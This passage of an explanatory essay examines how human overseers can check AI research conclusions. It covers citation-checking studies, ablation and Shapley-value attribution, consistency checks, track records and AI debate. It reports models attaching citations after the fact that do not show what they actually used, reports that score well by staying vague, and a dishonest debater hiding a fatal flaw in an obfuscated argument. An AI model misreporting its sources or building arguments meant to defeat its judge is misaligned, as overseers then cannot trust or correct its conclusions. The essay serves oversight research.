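But a tool can also narrow an overseer's attention, as GPT-4's research questions seem to have done. The same model wrote both the questions and the answer people were checking, so its mistakes about the law or the surgery could also affect where the questions led people to look. A checklist would be safer if somebody who hadn't seen the answer wrote it, and if the overseer had to add at least one question of their own.

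## Do citations let a reader check a synthesis?

AI research tools usually put citations after their claims, so an overseer who doubts a claim can open the cited page and check it. But when the AI draws a conclusion by combining several sources, no single page supports the whole conclusion, so opening one isn't enough to check it.

### How a citation check works

Opening every link by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the job. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which search the web many times before writing a long report. Their software splits each report into sentences and pairs every sentence with its citations. It pairs a citation at the end of a passage with all the uncited sentences before it. It then fetches each cited page and scores each pair on whether the link opens, whether the page is on the right topic, and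 whether it supports the facts in the sentence. A language model makes the last two judgments.

The test covered 14 models and 130 research questions. Four of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

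Seven other models from the same three companies fell within the ranges in the table. All of these have successors, which may do better. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) gives a similar range, 40 to 80%, from another evaluation, DeepTRACE.

The agents' citations supported their claims less often when the agents searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still opened and the pages were still on topic at least 92% of the time, so a reader who only glanced at the pages would not have noticed the problem.

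The scoring method may explain part of the fall, which the researchers attribute to information overload. Suppose a report states that the chemical plant shipped the banned chemical, and cites both the shipping manifest and the customs log. The sentence fails when checked against each document alone, although the two together nearly prove it. An agent that reads more pages probably writes more sentences that rely on several sources together.

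Showing the judge all of a sentence's sources at once avoids that problem. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this for three open research systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checking each agent's output against the material that agent had received. In two of the systems, summaries of single pages had mistakes in 1% and 15% of the sampled sentences. In the third, Nvidia's AI-Q, summaries that combined several pages had mistakes in 62%. The systems use different models, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap.

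Many of these mistakes were in the citations, not the facts. The agent that writes AI-Q's final report introduced 85% of the report's errors, but only about 31% of those were statements that its inputs didn't support. In the rest, the statement matched the agent's notes, but the citations were missing or incomplete, or the notes had no citation. A failed check is therefore a reason to look further, but only weak evidence that a sentence is false.

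A correct answer is weak evidence of good citations. In *L-MARS*, Yuan and Wang (2026) tested AI systems on 50 multiple-choice questions about recent changes in the law. GPT-5.4 mini with its built-in web search answered 90% correctly, but the pages it cited fully supported only 23% of its cited claims. A simple system that fetched pages before drafting an answer also got 90% right, but the pages it cited fully supported 75% of its cited claims.

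The AI judge can be wrong too. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers changed the page numbers in legal citations to wrong ones, and GPT-5 still accepted some of the citations. In about two-thirds of the cases it accepted, it wrote that the page "explicitly says" or "expressly states" something that wasn't there. An overseer can at least have software search the page for any words the judge claims to quote.

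### Claims with no page behind them

Suppose three invoices show that a plant bought 12, 13 and 15 tonnes of an ingredient, and an AI system reports that it bought 40 tonnes in all. No invoice contains that total. A reader can check it by adding the three figures, but can't tell from these invoices whether there was a fourth.

To check a claim that a plant uses more electricity at night than any similar plant, a reader needs the figures for that plant and all similar ones. If the system writes that it found no record of a clean inspection, it has no page to cite. The evidence is the search itself, so the reader needs to know where the system looked and what search terms it used.

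Automatic checks often skip such claims. According to *DEER* (2025), existing checkers typically verify only sentences with an explicit citation. DEER's own method traces an uncited claim back to citations earlier in the report, which helps if one of the cited pages contains the claim. The instructions for the AI judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) exempt any "summary following already cited claims" from needing a citation. This makes sense for a sentence that only repeats those claims, but a conclusion that combines them into a new one usually appears in the same place and looks similar. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn of confident syntheses that combine several papers into a claim that none of them makes.

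Suppose an AI system describes each of the five reports about the plant in a sentence with an accurate citation, then says that together they make it 96% likely that the plant produces the banned chemical. An overseer opens all five links and finds nothing wrong. But the 96% depends on the five reports being independent, which the system never stated. If three of them came from the former employee, the right figure is 75%. A citation check can't catch this error because the system wrote no sentence about independence. The overseer could require it to write one, such as "no two of these reports come from the same person", and to show its evidence.

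A report can also score well by leaving claims out or wording them too vaguely to check, since, as Ding and colleagues point out, such claims don't count against it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) notes that a report can present mixed evidence as decisive even when each of its claims has support. For example, if a study found that a filter removes a chemical only from cold water, the sentence "a study found that the filter works" has a real source but omits the condition.

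### Testing whether the sources are independent

Zhao and colleagues, who found shared origins behind the links in a third of one search assistant's answers, have built a test for this. A judge goes through up to six steps and stops at the first one the answer fails. The table shows where the same 256 answers stopped:

| Step | Answers that failed here |
|---|---|
| 1. The main claim cites an existing, relevant page | 23 |
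| 2. At least two cited sources support it | 4 |
| 3. Those sources have at least two independent origins | 85 |
| 4. The answer notices any conflict between the pages | 32 |
| 5. It doesn't overstate or understate agreement, and says which sources disagree | 25 |
| 6. It weighs the sources' authority, date and consistency | 2 |
| Passed every step | 85 |

Missed conflicts may be more common than the fourth row suggests, because answers that failed an earlier step were never checked for them. But failing the third step isn't always serious, since one good source is enough for a fact like the date of a treaty.

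Zhao and colleagues tested how well models can apply these criteria on 1,160 cases, which they built by rewriting answers and adding documents where necessary. The best open-weight model they tried, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached the right verdict in 87% of them. A model with only 4 billion parameters was right in 38% at first and 84% after training. These cases are probably clearer than real ones, since human experts had removed 332 whose verdicts they disagreed with. The judge also gets only the question, the retrieved pages and the answer, so it may miss that sources share an origin when this isn't apparent from the text.

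The researchers then used the small trained model to reward another model for better-grounded answers. The second model's average score rose from 2.8 to 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means passing every step. The share of answers that passed every step rose only from 5% to 10%, and better writing can't add an independent source when the pages include none.

Passing a citation check doesn't show that the sources are good. The plant's own press release fully supports the sentence "the plant makes only pesticide", whether or not it is true. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) notes that citation checks generally ignore whether a source suits the question. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that follows the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the passage, to the reliability of the source. The test by Zhao and colleagues covers more of that chain than most, but it takes each page's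 authority from a label on the page, and its final version weighs authority only when sources conflict.

### When experts check the claims

Perhaps a specialist could do better by judging each claim against the whole literature instead of just the cited page. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DeepFact* with PhD-level researchers who had published in the relevant fields. Each researcher proposed questions for an AI system to research, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. Huang's team hid some claims with known answers among the rest and planted an error in most of them, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out a qualification.

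Without an AI agent's verdicts, the experts judged 87 of the 143 hidden test claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims contained planted errors. The experts didn't know that proportion, so the comparison isn't a fair measure of their skill. But they missed at least 33 of the planted errors, since they made 56 mistakes and only 23 claims had no planted error. They might have scored better on an ordinary mix of claims. Among the other claims in the test set, which the researchers had picked for importance and risk, 27% were unsupported.

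Huang and colleagues concluded that experts' first answers shouldn't be the final standard, so they made the benchmark revisable. An AI agent researches each claim. If it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence, and an expert decides whether the label or the agent's verdict is better supported. The agent is scored only after the expert settles these disputes. Over three rounds, each with a stronger agent, the share of hidden test claims with correct labels rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

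The first round shows where the improvement came from:

| Who was right at first | Claims | Right after the expert's review |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 64 | 64 |
| Only the agent | 40 | 32 |
| Only the expert | 23 | 19 |
| Neither | 16 | 0 |

The agent alone was right about 104 claims and the expert alone about 87, but after the review the expert was right about 115. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, by contrast, people who checked GPT-4's answers did no better than GPT-4. The experts here knew the subject, and they could see where to look from their disagreements with the agent. The last row is worrying because the review corrected none of the claims that both had gotten wrong.

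The later gains are harder to interpret because the agents improved and the experts were seeing the same claims again. Labeling 944 claims from 20 reports took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes per claim.

An agent can do some of this checking more cheaply. The researchers' checker, which runs on GPT-4.1, agreed with the final labels 83% of the time and cost $1.16 per claim. The best older tool, which matches claims to short extracts from web pages, agreed 59% of the time. But versions of the new checker had helped revise those labels, so its score may be somewhat too high.

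### Citations added afterwards

A cited page can support a claim even if the model didn't use that page to produce it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a citation's *correctness*, whether it supports the claim, from its *faithfulness*, whether it shows what the model actually used. A model can write a fact it learned in training and then attach any page that agrees, which makes the citation correct but unfaithful.

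Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a test that Wallat and colleagues devised in 2025. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one of them. The researchers then copy four words from its answer into a passage it didn't cite and ask the question again. In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there.

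About one citation in seven moved to the altered passage on two of the three sets of Wikipedia-based questions. The rate was one in eleven on the third set and one in 34 on a set based on other web pages. When the model saw the same passages without the extra words, it didn't cite that passage for the claim, so the added words must have caused the change. Some of these moves may be reasonable, because the altered passage now seems to say something relevant, but they show that a few matching words can be enough to attract a citation. Three search agents trained to give correct answers were no better than the model they started from, and one of them was slightly worse.

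Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory instead of from the passages they are given. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one wherever it appeared in the passages, so a model that still gave the original fact was answering from memory. Across six small models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims still had a citation, about the same share as for claims that came from the passages.

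These rates depend on how the test is set up. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when dates were changed by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they were changed by more than a century, presumably because an absurd date is easier to reject. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. It often gave the false date but added that the source seemed to be wrong, which is better than either outcome the test was designed to detect.

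Automatic support checks were no better than chance at identifying which claims the model had made from memory rather than from the cited passage. In the experiment, this was partly a failure of the checkers, because the altered passage contradicted the claim and a careful reader would have noticed. In ordinary use, the passage would usually agree with the model's memory, and then even a perfect support check would not reveal that the claim came from memory.

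A correct but unfaithful citation is good enough for a reader who only wants to check a date. Unfaithfulness matters more for a fused conclusion. Suppose a model remembers an old newspaper story that accused the plant, decides that the plant is guilty, and then finds five reports that fit. All five citations are correct, but the model had no reason to look for the clean inspection. And if the former employee later retracts their statement, nobody can tell from the citations how much the verdict depended on it. To find out, someone has to change what the model reads and run it again. Removing a document to do this is called *ablation*.

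### Pages that a second reader can't open

Some cited pages don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that between 5 and 18% of the web addresses cited by ten AI systems didn't open. Between 3 and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, so the systems probably invented them, though a few may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

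Broken links are one of the easier problems to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that tests web addresses, fewer than 1% of the links in their final answers were confirmed as broken, although the tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20%.

An auditor may be unable to open a link that worked earlier. Yuan and Wang had one person, helped by an AI agent that fetched pages, recheck a sample of 65 claims from their legal systems. The person couldn't reach 15 of the 20 pages that the AI judge had reached, but did reach 10 that the judge had labelled unreachable. Between them they reached 30 pages, but both reached only 5 of these. Because each reached pages that the other couldn't, the person's failures don't show that three-quarters of the judge's pages had disappeared.

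Yuan and Wang suggest three causes. Some pages may have gone offline or come back between the two checks. The person and the judge also used different network connections, which websites may treat differently, and they applied slightly different definitions of "unreachable". The sample deliberately included many unusual cases, so it can't show how common the problem is.

If a cited source, such as a laboratory's report on a river sample, has moved or changed since the AI system used it, opening the link won't show an auditor whether the system read it correctly. The auditor needs a copy saved when the system used it.

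## Can a conclusion be tested without following its reasoning?

An overseer can test a conclusion without knowing how an AI system reached it. One way is to change what the system reads, run it again and check whether its answer changes as much as it should. For the chemical plant, we can calculate exactly how much it should change.

### Removing reports

The simplest version, called *leave-one-out*, removes one report at a time. A correct system would give these probabilities:

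| Evidence about the plant | Everything included | One report removed | Whole group removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent reports | 96% | 90% | 10% |
| Three reports from the employee, plus the satellite image and the river sample | 75% | 75% (one of the employee's) | 50% (all three of the employee's) |
| The shipping manifest and the customs log | 96% | 10% | 10% |

Each of the five independent reports looks minor when removed alone, although together they account for the whole rise from 10%. Each of the employee's three reports looks worthless when removed alone, because the other two still contain the same account. The manifest and the log support the case only in combination, so removing either one makes it fail.

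A system that wrongly treated the employee's reports as independent would start at 96% instead of 75%, and would fall to 90% after losing one of them. So an overseer who knows that some reports share an origin can remove one and check that the system's estimate stays the same. The test can mislead an overseer who doesn't know this, because a report whose removal changes nothing may be irrelevant, or it may be one of several copies that the conclusion depends on.

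Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens with long documents. One polling report gave the share of voters who had seen more mudslinging than usual in a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The researchers took facts that a document stated more than once and that a model had reported correctly. They first hid only the place that a benchmark listed as the source, then every place they had found. These shares of the answers stayed correct:

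| Model | Listed place hidden | Every known place hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

For 41 to 56% of the answers, hiding one place where the document stated the fact made no difference, but hiding all of them did. Each model had only 25 to 32 such answers, and some answers did not change in the second test because the number was still visible in a figure or a logo. The researchers chose these documents because they repeated the fact. In a broader sample of questions, about one in five involved a fact that the document stated more than once, and among questions on financial reports, about half did.

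One remedy is to find the copies first and remove them together. Software that did this for three of the models closed 78% of the gap between hiding one copy and hiding all of them, but it found only about half of the pages with copies in the full documents.

### Sharing out the credit

The *Shapley value* gives each report a share of the credit that takes the other reports into account. Imagine adding the reports one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how far each one moves the log-odds when it arrives. A report's Shapley value is its average movement over all the orders. For *n* reports, with *L* for the log-odds that a set of reports produces, it is

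$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\,L(\text{earlier reports and } i) - L(\text{earlier reports})\,\big]$$

Multiplying the odds by 3 adds 1.10 to their natural logarithm. An independent report adds 1.10 wherever it comes in the order. One of the employee's three reports adds 1.10 if it comes before the other two, which happens in a third of the orders, and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds 0.37 on average. The manifest adds 5.49 if it comes after the customs log, which happens in half the orders, and otherwise adds nothing.

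| Report | Log-odds lost when it is removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| An independent report | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| One of three copies | 0 | 0.37 |
| The manifest or the log | 5.49 | 2.75 |

Shapley values always add up to the total change in the log-odds, but leave-one-out scores don't always do so. They add up to 0 instead of 1.10 for the three copies, and to twice the true total for the manifest and the log.

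A low Shapley value doesn't prove that a report is a copy, because an independent report with a likelihood ratio of only 1.44 would also score 0.37. An overseer can tell the two apart by also removing the report, which would lower the log-odds by 0.37 if it is independent and change nothing if it is a copy. Shapley values also describe how a system used its reports, which may not be how it should have used them. If a system double counted, each of the employee's reports would score 1.10.

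The main drawback is the amount of computation it takes, because the system has to run on every combination of reports. Five reports have 32 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) finds the calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates each source's influence with fewer runs than leave-one-out. The software removes a random selection of sources, usually about half, and measures how probable the model's original statement still is. After repeating this with other selections, it fits a weighted sum that predicts the result from which sources were present, and each source's weight becomes its score. The fitting method favours explanations with few sources, which suits most statements and keeps the number of runs low. In one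 example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98. When somebody had planted a malicious instruction in the text, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

Other methods reduce the computation that leave-one-out itself requires. *AttriBoT* (2024), for example, can use a smaller model in place of the full model to narrow down the sources worth testing.

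ContextCite also splits credit among copies. For the plant, the weighted sum would give each of the employee's reports about 0.27, since a report matters only in the quarter of selections that leave out both of the others. Yuan, Yao and colleagues found a similar effect in real documents. The passage listed as stating a fact ranked between second and third on average when the fact had no copies, but it ranked thirteenth and received about a third of the score when there was a copy. An overseer who examined only the top few sources would often miss a passage that had been copied.

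ContextCite also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which companies often don't reveal. An overseer can use the system's stated probability instead, but must allow for variation between runs. If the same input gives 92% on one run and 97% on the next, a fall from 96% to 90% after a change to the input means little until the overseer has run both versions several times.

### Repeating a report

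An overseer can also test for double counting by giving the system the same report twice. The first time, a report about the plant with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise the probability from 10% to 25%. The overseer then adds the report again, clearly labelled as a copy, and the answer should stay at 25%. If it rises to 50%, the system has counted the report twice. If it rises to 33%, the system has given the copy a little over a third of the weight of a new report.

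A system that ignores all evidence would also pass, so the overseer should run a second version with an independent report of the same strength and check that the answer rises to 50%. This check matters because GPT-6-Luna returned the starting probability unchanged in about half of the cases that Shao and colleagues gave it. A fall below 25% would also be a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a similar mistake when it rejected every claim that came with a note about a shared source.

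A system that passes has shown only that it discounts labeled copies. The overseer can next remove the label, and then reword the copy as well. Exactly 25% is too strict a standard for a reworded copy without a label, because the system can't be sure that the second report isn't independent. But an answer of 50% would show that it treats different wording as proof of a separate origin.

### Did the system use its sources?

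The quickest way to check whether a model's memory is affecting the result is to run the system without any reports. It should return the 10% that the inspectors started with. If it returns 25%, the model's memory has had as much effect as an extra report. The source could be an old news story based on the same former employee, in which case adding the employee's statement would count the same account twice.

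A model doesn't always use what it can remember. Abbas and colleagues replaced facts in passages with false ones. In 220 cases, Qwen2.5-7B could give the original fact without any passages, but it still followed the altered passage in 191 of them. The better test is therefore to alter a source and see whether the answer changes to match. For the plant, the overseer could change the container number in the customs log so that it no longer matches the manifest. The probability should then fall to 10%.

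The overseer has to make the change everywhere. Abbas's team at first altered only the text of the passages, so a passage about events in "2029" could still have "2016" in its title. The unchanged titles roughly doubled the share of answers that the team attributed to memory.

Detecting the use of memory without altering anything would be more convenient. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods by how often each ranked a claim from memory above a claim from the passages, so guessing would score 50%. Leave-one-out scored 54 to 67%, depending on the model, and ContextCite scored 51% on the only model it was tested on. The best methods compared how the model predicted the disputed fact with and without the passages, and averaged 79%. Even so, fewer than half of the claims they flagged had come from memory.

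Looking inside the model gives better predictions, though for a narrower question. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used questions that a model could answer from memory. They ran the model once with a passage that agreed with its answer, such as Paris, and once with a passage that gave a different answer, such as Rome. They recorded the model's internal state at each layer, subtracted one run from the other, and used the size of the difference to predict whether the model would answer Paris or Rome when the passage said Rome. On 112 such conflicts, this method ranked the choices correctly 96% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. ContextCite scored 87%, far better than in Abbas's experiment. The two teams used different models and questions, and it isn't clear why the results differ so much.

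Yu's team also tried to change the model's choice. The size of the difference didn't help, but pushing the internal state in one particular direction, which had been a poor predictor of the choice, made Llama switch from its memory to the passage in 24 of 110 cases. An auditor who finds a signal that predicts a model's choices therefore may not have found what causes them. A model's parts also don't always behave consistently. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that components that favour the document and those that favour memory can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

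None of this shows whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the document when the two agree, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. If a passage says Paris and the model would have said Paris anyway, replacing the passage with one about Rome shows how the model responds to new evidence, but not why it first said Paris. Knowing how the model responds is enough for many decisions. For example, an overseer who wants to know whether the verdict on the plant would change if the employee retracted their statement can add a retraction and see.

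### Asking related questions

An overseer can check whether a system's probabilities are consistent without knowing any of the right answers. If the system gives an 80% chance that the plant makes the banned chemical, and a 50% chance that it exports the chemical if it makes it, then it must give a 40% chance that the plant does both. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a check of this kind. Other checks are that the probabilities of a claim being true and being false must add up to 100%, and that a narrower claim can't be more probable than a broader one that it implies. The overseer can ask the questions in separate conversations so that the system can't adjust one answer to fit another.

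Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how inconsistent a set of answers was by treating the probabilities as prices for bets. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on stocks. One model gave a 40.00% chance that the return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it, and 81.67% for the two ranges together. If each winning bet pays $1, somebody could buy the first two bets for 78.33 cents, sell the third for 81.67 cents, and keep 3.34 cents whatever happened, because the payouts cancel. A set of bets that wins in every outcome is called a *Dutch book*, and one exists exactly when the probabilities are inconsistent.

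The guaranteed profit per dollar staked averaged about 0.2 cents for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents for the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, but the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate. Models were less consistent on questions that linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase inconsistency tenfold.

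Models look better on easier checks, and most did very well on the two simple ones in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025). *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training one small model on outcomes reduced its inconsistency by 15% overall but increased it by 46% for questions and their opposites.

People can also use inconsistencies between answers to correct them. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) took a forecasting system based on GPT-5.1 and generated several related questions for each original one. A second model, trained for the purpose, read all the answers and their reasoning, then revised the probabilities. This cut inconsistencies by 82 to 90% and improved accuracy, measured by the Brier score, by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, accuracy improved by only 2.7%.

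Making answers consistent is much easier than making them right. When the researchers moved each set of probabilities to the nearest consistent set, every inconsistency disappeared, but accuracy improved by only 2.8%. An untrained model asked to reconcile the answers also removed every inconsistency, but made accuracy 4% worse. An overseer should therefore run these checks on the system's original answers, because once a tool has forced the numbers to agree, their agreement is no longer evidence that they are right.

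No check of this kind detects double counting. A system that counts the employee three times can put the probability of guilt at 96% and of innocence at 4%, which add up to 100%.

### Track records

People can check whether conclusions given a 96% probability are true 96% of the time only by comparing them with outcomes. A system is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

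Calibration alone isn't enough. If one plant in ten makes the banned chemical, a system that assigns every plant a 10% probability is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help inspectors tell the plants apart. Its Brier score is 0.09, and a useful system has to score lower than that on the same plants.

AI systems now have good records of predicting future events. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. That comparison relies on extrapolation because the superforecasters last made predictions in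 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, emphasizes this limitation in *Not So Fast*.

A live contest avoids that problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

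Even a short record can be informative. Suppose an overseer worries that a system which claims about 96% confidence is really right only 75% of the time, perhaps because it double counts. They check 20 of its past conclusions and find that at least 19 were right. A system that is right 75% of the time would do that well with a probability of

$$20 \times 0.75^{19} \times 0.25 + 0.75^{20} \approx 0.024$$

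or 2.4%. For a system that is right 96% of the time, the probability is 81%. Such a record is therefore about 33 times as probable if the system's confidence is justified.

The calculation holds only if the 20 cases are independent. If they all relied on one informant, the conclusions would be right or wrong together, and a system that trusted the informant would have a 75% chance of getting all 20 right. An overseer who checks a track record has to look for sources shared between cases, just as they do with the evidence for a single conclusion.

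A good forecasting record may also come from copying someone else's forecasts. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the market's price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were given and none reliably beat it. Copying the price would have earned an excellent score, but it would be impossible on a question about a chemical plant, for which there is no market.

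### When outcomes don't arrive

The higher the stated confidence, the more cases it takes to check. The hundred faint reports about the plant justified 99.9% confidence if each had a likelihood ratio of 1.1. An overseer would need about 3,000 independent cases without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that a system is wrong in at most one in a thousand such conclusions. Intelligence agencies don't write that many estimates about secret weapons programmes, and they may wait years to learn whether one was right.

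Test results can depend mostly on questions that resolve quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and most of those are short-term. An auditor who can't wait for the rest to resolve might test the system on old cases, but the model may have learned in training how they ended. To avoid this, Andrews and Sarkar used dates after the release of their main model.

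A good forecasting record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, than on ordinary ones. Forecasts of AI progress have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but it did. Forecasts can also be good on average but poor in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million crowd forecasts, which were generally well calibrated but biased in some of the most consequential areas.

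For the plant, the track record would have to come from similar plants with similar sources. A system that did well when sources were honest may do badly when a company forges manifests, and one version's track record may not apply to the next version of the model.

Inspectors also tend to learn the truth only about the cases they act on. Suppose a system assesses 200 plants and flags 20, and inspectors visit those 20 and find the banned chemical at 19. Almost all the flags were correct, but nobody has visited the other 180 plants, so the inspectors don't know how many of those also have the chemical. To find out, they would have to visit some of the 180 at random, including plants that the system rated as almost certainly free of it.

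## Can debate, decomposition or a second AI make the check manageable?

An overseer who can't read a thousand documents may still be able to answer a few small questions about them. The hard part is finding questions whose answers settle whether the conclusion is sound.

### Splitting the judgment into parts

Decomposition splits a judgment into questions that people can answer separately. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes one version, *factored cognition*, in which a person breaks a hard task into subtasks short enough to manage. For the five reports about the chemical plant, the overseer needs to know whether each report is genuine (5 questions), how strongly each points to guilt (5), and whether any two share an origin (10, one for each pair). A small team could answer these 20 questions in a day.

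A thousand reports would raise 2,000 questions about single reports and 499,500 about pairs. The answers about strength would also have to be very accurate. The hundred faint reports about the plant justified 99.9% confidence if each had a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Suppose people's estimates of these ratios are typically 5% too high or too low. If the errors are random, most of them cancel, and the combined odds are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.05¹⁰, or 1.6. If every estimate is 5% too high, the factor is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, and the reports justify only 92% confidence.

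Splitting the work can also hide evidence that shows up only when someone compares several documents. If one person reads the shipping manifest and another reads the customs log, nobody notices that the container numbers match.

### How a debate narrows the question

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AIs find the decisive question for a human judge. Both agents get the same question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers train the agents on many of these games. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

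"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two agents debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can check that claim without comparing everything else about the two places.

A debate can also locate one error in a large body of evidence. Suppose Alice claims that a thousand invoices add up to 40,000 tonnes of the ingredient, and Bob thinks this is too much. Alice gives a subtotal for each half of the invoices. If the total is too high, at least one subtotal must be too high, and Bob picks it. They repeat this with the half he picked, and after ten steps the judge has only one invoice to read. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to check a count of prime numbers.

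Debate also helps people check claims that evidence is missing. If Alice claims that no file records a clean inspection of the plant, Bob has a reason to search all the files, and he can refute her by producing one that does.

The agents can trace a disputed report to its origin in the same way. Suppose Alice presents the plant's night-time electricity use as evidence independent of the former employee's statement. Bob says the figures came from the employee. Alice answers that they came from a power company's bill. Bob then produces the email in which the employee typed them out, and the judge has to read only that email.

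This works only if the judge can trust that the email is real. A debate about how a coin landed, for example, is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Irving and colleagues allow agents to reveal small parts of evidence that is too large to read, but those parts must be genuine.

Halving also helps much less when an error is spread evenly across the reports. Suppose Alice gives each of 128 reports a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and Bob gives each 1.05. Their combined odds differ by a factor of almost 400. But after seven halvings, the judge has one report left, and nobody can tell by reading it whether its ratio is 1.1 or 1.05.

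### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions under rules like these, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an *obfuscated argument*.

To build such an argument for a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then defends each of them with two more statements chosen in the same way, which makes four statements, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and neither debater knows which one is false. A judge who checks one at random has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong with it.

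An honest debater can say that an argument must have a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments were long and fragile too. In honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, the largest disagreement over the probability of any final statement was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

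They concluded that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws. By that standard, a hundred independent, faint reports are more trustworthy than they look. The probability of guilt stays above 50% if at least 24 are good, so at least 77 would have to be worthless to bring it below that. If that many were worthless, an overseer who checked three at random would pick at least one of them about 99% of the time. This helps if a check can expose the worthless reports as forgeries, but not if they are genuine documents with a likelihood ratio of 1.0 instead of 1.1.

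### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a form of debate in which an honest debater needs far less computation than in earlier forms. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which is impractical for a very large body of evidence. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to remove this requirement.

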